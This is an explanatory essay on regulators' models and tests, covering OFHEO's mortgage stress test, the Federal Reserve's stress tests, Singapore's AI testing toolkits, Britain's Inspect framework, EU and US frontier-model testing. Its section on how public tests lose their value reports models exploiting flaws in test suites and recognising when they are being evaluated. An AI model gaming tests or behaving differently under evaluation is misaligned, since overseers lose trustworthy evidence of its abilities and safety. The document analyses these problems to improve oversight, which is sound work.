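American financial regulators run their own models on the firms they supervise and turn the results into legal requirements, whereas Ofcom can order a platform to run someone else's detector. In a stress test, a regulator's model estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The regulator uses the estimate to decide how much capital the bank must have. Capital is money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses before the bank becomes insolvent.

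Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, and the model estimates that a severe recession would cost it $4 billion after counting the income it would still earn. If the minimum for a bank of that size is $4.5 billion of capital, the regulator makes it hold $8.5 billion, so that it would still meet the minimum at the worst point of the recession. The bank may fail if the estimate is too low, and has to raise money it doesn't need or lend less if the estimate is too high.

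The models in these stress tests are statistical models simple enough to write out as equations, rather than modern AI, but they offer the longest record of a supervisor's model binding its firms. The first took effect in 2002, and a housing crash six years later showed how well it worked.

### A mortgage model fixed in a published rule

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American home loans or guarantee them against default. In mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise the two companies and required it to set their capital requirements with a stress test, which took OFHEO almost a decade to develop. When the test came into force, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded, in a paper for a series called Fannie Mae Papers, that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively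 zero" risk of insolvency.

Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it applied. In September 2008 the government deemed them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) explains why the test gave no warning.

OFHEO's model estimated the chance that a mortgage would default in a given quarter. It used the loan's age, its size relative to the value of the house, the probability that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth, and a few other facts, such as whether the owner was an investor. A second equation estimated the chance that the borrower would repay early. OFHEO fitted both to a 10% sample of loans made between 1979 and 1997.

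Each quarter, OFHEO used the model to simulate how the companies' current loans would perform over ten years. House prices in the simulation followed the path they had taken in Texas and its neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. OFHEO calculated the losses twice, once with rising interest rates and once with falling ones, then added 30% to the worse result to cover bad management and operational failures.

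### Rebuilding the forecasts

Because OFHEO had published every equation and coefficient, Frame and colleagues could rerun the model years later on commercial data about individual loans. They looked only at 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which were about three-quarters of the companies' business. They also gave the model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so any error had to come from how it represented borrowers rather than from a forecast that missed the crash.

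The model's errors were fairly small between 2002 and 2006. Then the two-year default rate rose to about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008, four to five times the model's prediction, which stayed at around 0.5%.

Frame and colleagues next re-estimated the same equations every quarter, using the latest seven years of loans. That alone cut the errors after 2006 by about half. One reason was that small down payments had become much riskier. Borrowers who had put down less than 10% were about four times as likely to default as those who had put down at least 40% in data from before 2000, and 16 times as likely in data from 2001 to 2008.

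A third version added local unemployment, county-level house prices, borrowers' credit scores and whether borrowers had documented their income. The table shows how each version would have affected capital under OFHEO's hypothetical recession. Losses are a share of outstanding loans, and 0.45% was the minimum capital the law required for guarantees, regardless of the stress test result.

| Version of the model | When estimated losses first passed 0.45% | Estimated losses when the government took over |
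|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

The original model would have required more than the flat minimum only in the quarter when the companies collapsed. Re-estimating it would have given nine months' warning. That result depends little on hindsight, because OFHEO could have collected the same data at the time. The third version is more open to the charge of hindsight, because Frame and colleagues chose its extra variables after the crisis. Its short-term forecasts also overshot from 2008 onwards.

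The recession in OFHEO's scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with almost 18% in reality. Frame and colleagues criticise OFHEO for letting prices rise slightly in the first ten quarters of the scenario, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan. They don't blame it for failing to foresee a crash that surprised nearly everyone. If the scenario had used the actual fall in prices, the third version would have shown a shortfall in the second half of 2006, about two years before the collapse.

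Even then the test would have had a serious gap, because it covered only loans already on the books. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. According to the improved model, the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Congress's audit office had advised against including future loans in 2002, because any assumptions about them would be speculative.

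A better model would therefore have given a warning, but quite a late one. To raise capital quickly in 2007, the companies would have had to sell shares, charge more for guarantees or back fewer mortgages. Frame and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting tightening of mortgage lending could have made the crisis worse.

### Why OFHEO left the model alone

The 1992 law required OFHEO to consult the public on the test, publish it, and specify it in enough detail for anyone with the data to reproduce the results. OFHEO's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that "the model can't be a black box" because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to be able to anticipate their requirements. But once the coefficients were part of a regulation, OFHEO could not change one without amending it. The original regulation had taken five years to go from first proposal to final text, so the model was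 already old when it took effect.

Procedure can't fully explain why OFHEO left the estimates unchanged, because it made technical amendments to the rule in December 2006 without updating them. Politics probably mattered too. OFHEO relied on Congress for its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, the agency's initial budget for 2005 included a provision that withheld the money until its director left. An agency in that position would hesitate to propose a revision that raised the companies' capital requirements.

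Frame and colleagues also argue that publishing everything turned the test into a compliance exercise. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had less reason to invest in their own risk management and could take on risks that the published model didn't capture. For example, the model did not account for whether borrowers had proved their income, so the test required no more capital for a loan without that proof than for a fully documented one. The companies bought more of these loans without proof of income during the boom.

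However, the paper's results suggest that this was not the main problem. Lending standards at the two companies slipped only modestly, and adding credit scores and documentation to the model made little difference to the forecasts, while local unemployment and house prices made a much larger difference. The OFHEO case is good evidence against leaving a model unchanged for years but weak evidence against publishing it.

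Publication also made it possible to diagnose the failure, but only afterwards. An outsider in 2005 could read every equation but would have needed a large commercial dataset to discover that they no longer fitted, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not yet release data on individual loans.

### Secrecy at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, started with the opposite policy and for years described its stress-test models only in outline. It tested the 19 largest banks in 2009, during the financial crisis, and soon made the test annual. Banks must submit the data, but the Fed runs the models. Since 2020 the result has determined each large bank's "stress capital buffer", the capital it must hold above the minimum.

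The main argument for secrecy is that a bank can study a published model to find assets whose risk the model underestimates. If the bank buys more of these assets, its estimated losses fall while its real risk stays the same or grows. In a notice about disclosure, the Federal Reserve reported warnings that too much detail would let banks reverse-engineer the test. If many banks found the same weakness, they would also hold similar assets and might all lose money at once.

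The Fed has also argued that publishing its models in full could create a monoculture. Large banks run their own stress tests, partly to find risks peculiar to their business. If they had the Fed's full models, they could copy them, even with no intent to cheat, and be confident of getting the answer their supervisor wanted. Every bank would then overlook whatever the Fed had overlooked.

However, a bank whose losses the Fed overestimates has to hold more capital because of a calculation it can't inspect. It may suspect an error but can't show where it is. The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for the largest banks, points to research suggesting that reasonable changes in modelling assumptions can produce very different results. This sensitivity is a fair reason to let outsiders see the assumptions, and an equally good reason for a regulator not to rely on a single model, whether published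 or secret.

As a compromise, the Fed began disclosing significantly more information about its models in 2019, while withholding enough to preserve its "ability to independently test large banks' resilience" (Federal Reserve, 2019).

Secrecy may have protected the test less than its defenders hoped. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) compared the results of four rounds of testing. For banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, the estimated losses in the two years were "nearly perfectly correlated", so a bank could get a good idea of how it would compare with the others from the previous year's results. They concluded that the results were becoming less informative and recommended more varied scenarios.

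Results can be predictable without banks gaming the test. A bank that specialises in credit cards will lose heavily on cards in any recession, and American Banker attributed part of the predictability to the Fed's models and the banks' balance sheets having stabilised. A bank also can't tell from last year's loss which assets to buy to reduce the next one. But it can learn some of this by trial and error if it takes the same kind of test every year, so secrecy probably delays gaming more than it prevents it.

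### The lawsuit and the published models

On 23 December 2024 the Fed promised to seek comment on changes that would make its stress test more transparent and capital requirements less volatile. It attributed the decision to changes in administrative law (Federal Reserve, *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework*, 2024). Trade groups representing JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and other banks still sued the Fed that month. They complained that its opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust capital requirements (Hintze, 2026). Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

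In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose publishing the models in full for the first time, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*. The documents covered the equations, variables and assumptions, and the reasons for them. The Fed also proposed consulting the public on each year's scenarios before using them, and on any material change to the models.

While it considered the comments, the Fed ran the 2026 test mostly on the previous year's models and froze every bank's buffer until 2027. Bowman said waiting would let the Fed "correct any deficiencies" in the models (Mondo Visione, 2026). *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the banks' combined capital fell by less in the June results than in any test since 2020. Some banks would presumably have had lower requirements without the freeze, so this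 delay may have hurt the banks more than the public, whereas a freeze just before a crisis would hurt the public more.

The board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1. The fullest account is by 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The main changes are:

- The Fed will invite comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models.
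- From 2028 a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its two latest results. The Fed chose that date so that the average would include only models that had been through public comment.
- Banks with large trading operations will face two versions of a sudden market shock each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

The Fed expects these changes to cut the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about half, without materially affecting their overall level. Two-year averaging alone would have roughly that effect for a bank whose results fluctuate around a steady level. The annual change in a two-year average is half the difference between this year's result and the one from two years ago, and for such a bank that difference is typically no larger than the difference between consecutive years' results.

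Averaging is slow to reflect a real increase in a bank's risk. If a bank's estimated loss rises from 3% of its assets to 5% and stays there, the average reaches only 4% in the first year. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) makes this objection in its subtitle, which says averaging reduces the volatility of capital requirements, "Not Fragility".

Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the final rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and therefore the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, calls the test an increasingly hollow exercise and thinks the Fed should stop using it to set capital requirements. The Fed could then use stress tests flexibly to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would have much less reason to game the test, because the results wouldn't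 affect their capital requirements. But examiners would have more discretion, which the banks object to.

The banks' trade groups argue, plausibly, that public participation makes the test more accurate and lets banks plan their capital more carefully. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reports that two provisions of the final framework came from public comments. The Fed is also seeking comment on a better model of banks' non-interest income, to reflect the different ways they make money.

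Still, comments are likely to correct mainly the errors that overstate losses. A bank gains from paying experts to find those errors, but not from reporting errors that understate its losses. Better Markets or an academic could look for understated losses, but they have much less money at stake and less data. After passing the 2026 test, the largest banks paid out more to shareholders than ever before, according to 鲍, which gives an idea of how much a lower capital requirement can be worth.

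The Fed's estimate that overall capital will barely change doesn't settle the dispute over gaming either, because it is based on the assets banks hold today, and banks may buy different ones once they have studied the equations. Lending data should help settle the dispute within a few years. If tested banks expand faster than untested banks in the types of lending where the models are lenient, Barr's warning will look justified.

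The new procedure also brings the Fed closer to OFHEO's position, because the Fed must now consult before making a material change to a model. The Fed has important advantages over OFHEO, including scenarios that change every year and much more authority over the firms it supervises. But it might still put off a necessary update because consultation would be slow and the banks would oppose the change.

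### From mortgage equations to AI tools

An ageing model is even more dangerous in fraud detection. OFHEO's equations went badly wrong within about a decade of the last loans in the sample, even though mortgage borrowers weren't trying to defeat them. Fraudsters change their methods on purpose, often within weeks. A law that requires banks to use a fraud score should therefore let the operator retrain the model, as Hungary's law does, and set a performance standard instead of fixing the model itself.

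A good track record can also be misleading. OFHEO's errors were small from 2002 to 2006, but house prices were rising then, and almost any mortgage model would have looked adequate. Similarly, a detector that has performed well against familiar scams may be untested against a new one.

The argument for secrecy applies less well to Hungary and India. The Fed kept its models from the banks because the banks were taking the test. In Hungary and India, the people who might exploit the model are criminals, so the operator could show error rates, and even the model itself, to a few trusted experts at the banks without defeating the model's purpose. Government tests of AI models are more like the Fed's tests, because developers can train their models to do well on a published test.

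Publishing the equations would also achieve much less for modern AI. An economist can see from a model's equations that it ignores borrowers' income, and can object, but nobody can read the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network that way. Outsiders would instead need to run the system on cases they choose.

In one respect, though, AI detection tools are much easier to check than stress tests. Severe recessions are rare, so the Fed may wait many years to learn whether its estimates were right. A bank usually learns within days or weeks whether a payment it let through was fraudulent, because the victim complains. A supervisor with a fraud detector could publish the detector's miss rate every few months, whereas the Fed has no comparable figure.

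## Singapore and Britain: government software for testing AI models

Singapore and Britain publish their software for testing AI models, so a developer can run the tests, look for mistakes in them and practise for as long as it likes. Neither government requires firms to use the software. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, kept its stress-test models secret for years, partly so that banks couldn't prepare for them. The European Union has legal power to test the most capable AI models and is buying tests that it will keep private.

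### Singapore's three toolkits

Two Singaporean supervisors started the toolkits: the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is the central bank and financial supervisor.

| | AI Verify | Project Moonshot | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | IMDA, now through the AI Verify Foundation | The AI Verify Foundation | MAS and a consortium of companies |
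| What a firm tests | Models that sort or predict, such as one that ranks job applicants | Large language models and applications that use them, such as chatbots | Models in banking and insurance, such as one that scores loan applicants |
| What comes out | A report that combines test results with answers about the firm's procedures | Scores on sets of questions, and a record of attempts to make the model misbehave | An assessment of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency |

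An employer might use AI Verify to check a model that ranks job applicants. The employer runs the software on its own computers, with a set of past applications. The software measures whether the model makes more mistakes about women than about men, and how much small changes to an application affect its ranking. Staff also answer questions about procedures, such as who approved the model. AI Verify has no pass mark, so two employers with very different results can both advertise that they have used it.

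Moonshot combines fixed sets of questions with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or false answers, according to the OECD's *Project Moonshot*. An airline could use it to test whether a customer can talk its chatbot into promising a refund the airline doesn't offer. The AI Verify Foundation has since built Moonshot into a "Starter Kit" for testing the safety of such applications.

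Veritas grew out of 14 principles for responsible AI that MAS issued in 2018. Between 2020 and 2023, MAS and a group of financial institutions, consultancies and technology companies produced a method and software for applying those principles, according to Linklaters, a law firm. Lim reports in *MAS-led consortium releases version 2.0 of open-source framework* that the consortium had 32 members by the second version. Suppose a bank's model approves 75% of younger applicants who would repay a loan, but only 60% of older applicants who would. Software can measure that gap, but the bank has to decide whether it is acceptable. The bank must also estimate some of the figures, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

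### Companies that govern their own tests

IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation as a not-for-profit body to develop AI Verify and Moonshot. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, lists nine premier members: IMDA, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. The foundation also has more than 180 general members, including Meta and Singapore's three largest banks.

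Most of the premier members sell AI, so they have a stake in what the tests measure. If a test showed that Google's models invented facts more often than competitors' models, Google would have a reason to want a different test. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the toolkit in a collection of statements that IMDA published, but the tests are voluntary, so his praise did not commit Microsoft to taking them. Companies that build models also understand how they fail, though, and because they compete, they have a reason to object if one of them tries to weaken a test. Outsiders could also see the change, since the code is public.

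Companies that sell testing have a different interest. Resaro, one of the nine, helps to develop the toolkits. H2O.ai, an AI company, agreed to contribute benchmarks and code to Moonshot and sells its own evaluation product (*H2O.ai Collaborates With the AI Verify Foundation*, 2024). Both benefit if Singapore's tests resemble what they already sell. The foundation also has an accreditation scheme for AI testers. If Resaro applied, it would be seeking approval from a body it helps to govern.

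This arrangement still gives firms more influence over the tool than Hungarian banks have over the central fraud filter. A member that finds a fault in Moonshot can submit a correction, and a firm that dislikes the correction can keep using the old version.

### Do the MAS guidelines make testing compulsory?

On 7 October 2026 MAS issued guidelines on managing AI risk, which cover every financial institution in Singapore and every kind of AI. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that institutions should assess for themselves how best to meet the guidelines, given the nature and scale of their AI use. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 2028 (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).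 Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) lists testing, fairness and AI from third parties among the life cycle controls in the draft.

MAS will expect banks to test their AI, but apparently not with any particular toolkit. Neither Tan's report nor Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) mentions AI Verify, Moonshot or Veritas. A bank could presumably use its own tests or a vendor's.

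Firms come closer to being expected to use a newer product, the AI risk management toolkit that MAS released in March 2026. MAS developed it with 24 industry partners through a project called MindForge. The toolkit consists of a handbook and case studies, not software. *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (MLex, 2026) describes it as aligned with the draft guidelines, and Linklaters reports that the version for executives is meant to help firms implement them. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, thought that MAS would probably take both the guidelines and the handbook into account in inspections, although neither is legally binding.

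Banks have noticed that an optional aid can become a requirement. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group with about 150 members, asked MAS whether it planned an optional template for the inventory of AI systems that the draft called for. Its members were divided on whether they wanted one, "lest it becomes a prescriptive tool" (ASIFMA (2026)).

The rule on outside suppliers may lead more firms to use the toolkits than any recommendation would. Institutions are accountable for AI in the services they deliver even if someone else developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). ASIFMA had asked MAS to consider covering only AI that an institution procures itself. A small insurer that rents a chatbot can't inspect the model inside it, but it can use Moonshot for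 free to send the chatbot a few thousand questions and score the replies.

### How Inspect runs a test

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that studies and tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It can't order a developer to do anything, so it isn't a supervisor. On 10 May 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it released Inspect, a software framework that runs test suites on a model and records the results. The UK government presented Inspect as a way to give testers around the world a consistent approach. The Institute develops it with Meridian Labs, a company founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire.

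The documentation, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, includes a simple test of whether a model can keep track of what other people know. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. Where will Hannah look for it? Inspect handles the question in four steps:

1. The **dataset** supplies the question and the correct answer, "pantry".
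2. The **solver** gets an answer from the model. In this test, it asks the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, and then has it criticise and improve that answer.
3. The **scorer** marks the answer. A model may write a whole paragraph about the pantry, so a simple comparison of words could fail. The scorer instead asks a language model whether the reply matches the correct answer.
4. The **log** records what happened on each question, and a tester can open it in a viewer to see why the model lost marks.

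This question is easy because Hannah moved the sweater herself. A question about where Noah will look would be harder. The answer would be the bucket, because Noah left before she moved it, and a model that only tracks the sweater would get it wrong.

More demanding tests use the same parts. In a "capture the flag" test, the dataset describes a hacking challenge and the solver gives the model a sealed-off computer with software tools. The model has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, and the scorer checks whether the model's answer contains it.

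Two testers can run the same test on the same model and get very different scores if they use different settings. The current edition of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* gives a hacking example in which the model has three attempts at each challenge. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, a model with one attempt would solve 40% of the challenges and a model with three would solve 78%. Scores can also depend on which model marks the answers. Unless the tester names another model, the model under test marks its own written answers. That is probably harmless for a simple question, but a tester comparing two companies' models should use the same marker for both.

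### From voluntary tool to legal evidence

Inspect has become close to a standard among independent testers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that METR, an American organisation that measures what AI models can do, has built its testing platform on Inspect. It also reports that other governments' institutions, which it does not name, have adopted Inspect, and that more than 240 people have contributed code. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives avoiding duplicated work as one reason.

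A companion collection, Inspect Evals, supplies ready-made test suites. According to Arcadia Impact, which maintains the collection, users include the British institute, METR, the research organisation RAND and the US government's testing centre, CAISI. The collection grew from more than 90 tests in September 2025 to more than 200 in 2026. There is less public evidence about how frontier developers use Inspect in their own testing. Allaire hoped that governments, researchers and developers would collaborate through Inspect, and anyone can run it on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

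At present, a developer that thinks an Inspect test is unfair can say so publicly or stop giving the Institute early access to its models, so the Institute has to persuade developers that its tests are worth taking. In July 2024 the British government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed a law to do this.

If a law gave the Institute power to demand access, or to delay a release, its software would become legal evidence. A developer whose model failed would examine every setting, and a court might have to decide whether three is a fair number of attempts at a hacking challenge. That scrutiny would probably improve the tests, but it could also make the Institute slower to change them, since each correction would cast doubt on earlier decisions. The American mortgage regulator, in a similar position, left its model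 unchanged for years.

Developers would also have little reason to report bugs that make their models look safe, just as American banks have little reason to report errors that understate their losses.

### The EU's power to test models

The European Commission's AI Office already has the kind of power that Britain has only discussed. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, or to check whether the developer complies with the Act if the documents the office has requested are insufficient. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing.

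The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect in August 2026. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It doesn't require them to use the AI Office's software or any other particular product, but a free framework that several governments already use is an obvious way to comply.

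The AI Office is buying much of its testing capacity from contractors. The EU AI Act Newsletter described a tender of €9.08 million in six parts. Five cover particular dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- risks to society more broadly

The sixth part is for an "agentic evaluation interface", software for testing models that carry out tasks with tools. It is unclear whether this will build on Inspect. The Commission would have good reason to use Inspect, which already does much of this work and has an open-source licence that lets anyone use and modify it for free, as the Commission's open-source observatory, Interoperable Europe, has noted. But the contractor might prefer to write new software, and the Commission might not want its enforcement to depend on software maintained by a government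 outside the EU.

The test questions are separate from the framework. The five specialist contracts call for using existing evaluation tools and building new ones that are "private to the Commission", according to AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a research organisation, won the contract on weapons. One of its members, SecureBio (2026), will write the tests on biological threats and already had a contract for such tests with CAISI in the United States. Developers may therefore face private tests from two governments that rely on the same experts, and both governments may miss a route to a biological weapon if SecureBio overlooks it.

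### When developer and enforcer run the same software

Suppose a developer tests its new model with Inspect and reports that it solved 12% of a set of hacking challenges. The AI Office then repeats the test with the same software and what should be the same settings, and gets 30%. The two can compare their logs challenge by challenge to find out what went wrong. Perhaps the model refused to attempt some challenges in the developer's test, or the Office gave it more time. If they had used different software, they could argue at length about whether the tests measured the same thing.

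If the Office also gets 12%, that is good evidence that the developer ran the test honestly. It is weaker evidence that the model is a poor hacker, because both results could contain the same error. Inspect's public changelog, which the UK AI Security Institute maintains, records an example in which blank options in a multiple-choice question could shift the letters of the answers. If the second of four options was blank, the correct answer might move from C to B while the answer key still had C, and a model that chose correctly would lose the mark.

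On most tests, a developer whose model lost marks to a bug like this would look for the cause. But in a test of dangerous knowledge, lost marks make the model look safer, so the result would surprise neither the developer nor the enforcer, and the repeat test would reproduce it. An enforcer that uses Inspect would therefore be wise to run at least some of its tests on different software, or to have people read a sample of the logs.

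### How public tests lose their value

A public test may measure models' ability well in its first month and badly two years later, partly because developers train models on text and code from across the internet, which may include the test and its answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will get that fifth right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 68%.

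SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software projects, shows signs of this problem. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the description of a bug, not the project's files, and asked which file contained it. The best results were 76% on projects in SWE-bench and 53% on projects outside it. A model that had never seen the projects would have to guess from the description alone. Models may have memorised the test itself, or they may just know the projects in SWE-bench well, because these are popular and models have probably read a lot about them. Either way, a high score overstates how well a model would do on a company's private code.

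Developers can also tune their models to the score without seeing any answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), found that Meta tried 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of many versions inflates a score through luck alone. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points above the version's true level. Chatbot Arena had a record of the attempts, but a developer could try a thousand versions on a downloadable test, using its own computers, without anyone else finding out.

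Models can often recognise a test, too. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. Newer models are presumably better at this. The study didn't establish that models behave differently when they recognise a test, but a safety test is of little use if they do. Published questions are easier to recognise because a model may have read them, and private questions help only if they also look like ordinary requests.

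The fourth problem, errors in the tests, exists from the first day, but sharing the tests spreads it. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that did nothing could score 38% on the airline tasks of a well-known customer-service test. Some of the tasks were impossible, so the test counted leaving everything unchanged as success, and this error affected everyone who used those tasks.

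Users of Inspect Evals reported similar problems when Arcadia Impact asked them for feedback in September 2025. Six staff of the British institute and two from CAISI gave detailed replies. The problems included tests that crashed, badly configured tools, and models that got high scores by exploiting flaws in a test without anyone noticing. Some tests had begun to work differently because software they relied on had changed. Users no longer fully trusted the tests, so each checked them separately, repeating much of the work that a shared collection is supposed to save.

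Upkeep was also short of money. Under its contract with the British institute, Arcadia expected £53,000 for September to November 2025, enough for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, but it had asked for enough to pay for three. Arcadia reported this in an appeal for donations, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. Donors then provided the $50,000 it wanted. Even so, the budget is small for tests that several governments use to prepare for or check their examinations of frontier models. The EU's tender is worth more than 80 times the contract and donations combined, although it runs for longer and covers much more than maintenance.

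### What publication makes possible

Outsiders know about many of these faults because the tests are public. Anyone who doubted the result of a multiple-choice test could have read Inspect's code, found the shifted letters and proposed a correction, but a Hungarian bank that doubts a fraud score can see only a number from 1 to 100. One of the Institute's engineers, whom Arcadia quotes, says users' bug reports have guided Inspect's development.

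Repeating a result is also much cheaper. A university group can download the test, run it on the same model and compare the logs. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the public copy in Inspect Evals, according to another member of the Institute's staff. Without a public copy, each government would have to write its own software to check the others' findings, and few outside the richest countries could afford to.

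A government can keep most of the benefit of publication and avoid most of the damage by leaving Inspect's code open and loading private questions into it. Developers could still check how the software marks an answer, but they could not train on the answers. The Commission seems to be moving towards a similar split. A government could also keep changing the questions. The UK AI Security Institute lists one coding test, EvoEval, that rewrites older problems to give a "contamination-resistant view" of a model's ability.

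Outsiders can't find mistakes in private questions. The do-nothing agent's 38% might have gone unnoticed for years in a secret test. A government could reduce this problem by retiring a batch of questions every year and publishing it with the answers and each model's scores. Outsiders would find the errors late, but developers could then have wrong results corrected, and the test writers could avoid the same mistakes in the next batch.

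## United States: government testing of frontier models

The US government tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In June 2026 it stopped publishing its findings. The testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, can't order a developer to do anything, so like Britain's AI Security Institute it isn't a supervisor. Several bills in Congress would make testing or auditing compulsory.

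President Joe Biden's administration created the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) describes an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

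### Agreements with five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The department had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Trump's AI action plan and the directives of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

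Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its public release, looking mainly for capabilities that matter to national security. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that later in May the department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, so the companies' exact obligations are hard to determine.

### A secret test of hacking ability

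On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up a second voluntary route, concerned only with hacking. It has four steps:

1. Three departments (Treasury, War and Homeland Security) develop a classified test suite that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
2. A developer that wants to take part asks whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of War, decides.
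3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A partner could be a power company that uses the model to find and fix holes in its own systems before criminals have anything as good.

The government cannot stop a release at any of these steps, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still meet the order's terms. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

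Because the test is narrow, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be "covered". The government could evaluate it only if its developer had signed an agreement with CAISI.

The White House finished the detailed framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with invited companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it. It was still secret on 9 September, when a group of campaigners asked Trump, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to release it.

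Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since developers can train on published ones. That argument doesn't apply to most of the framework, which was expected to cover things like confidentiality, intellectual property and government access. Publishing a rule about who may see a developer's code, for example, wouldn't help anyone cheat on the tests. Secrecy also keeps companies that weren't invited from finding out how the government chooses trusted partners, a status that could be commercially valuable. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' fear that the government "may be quietly deciding who gets a head start".

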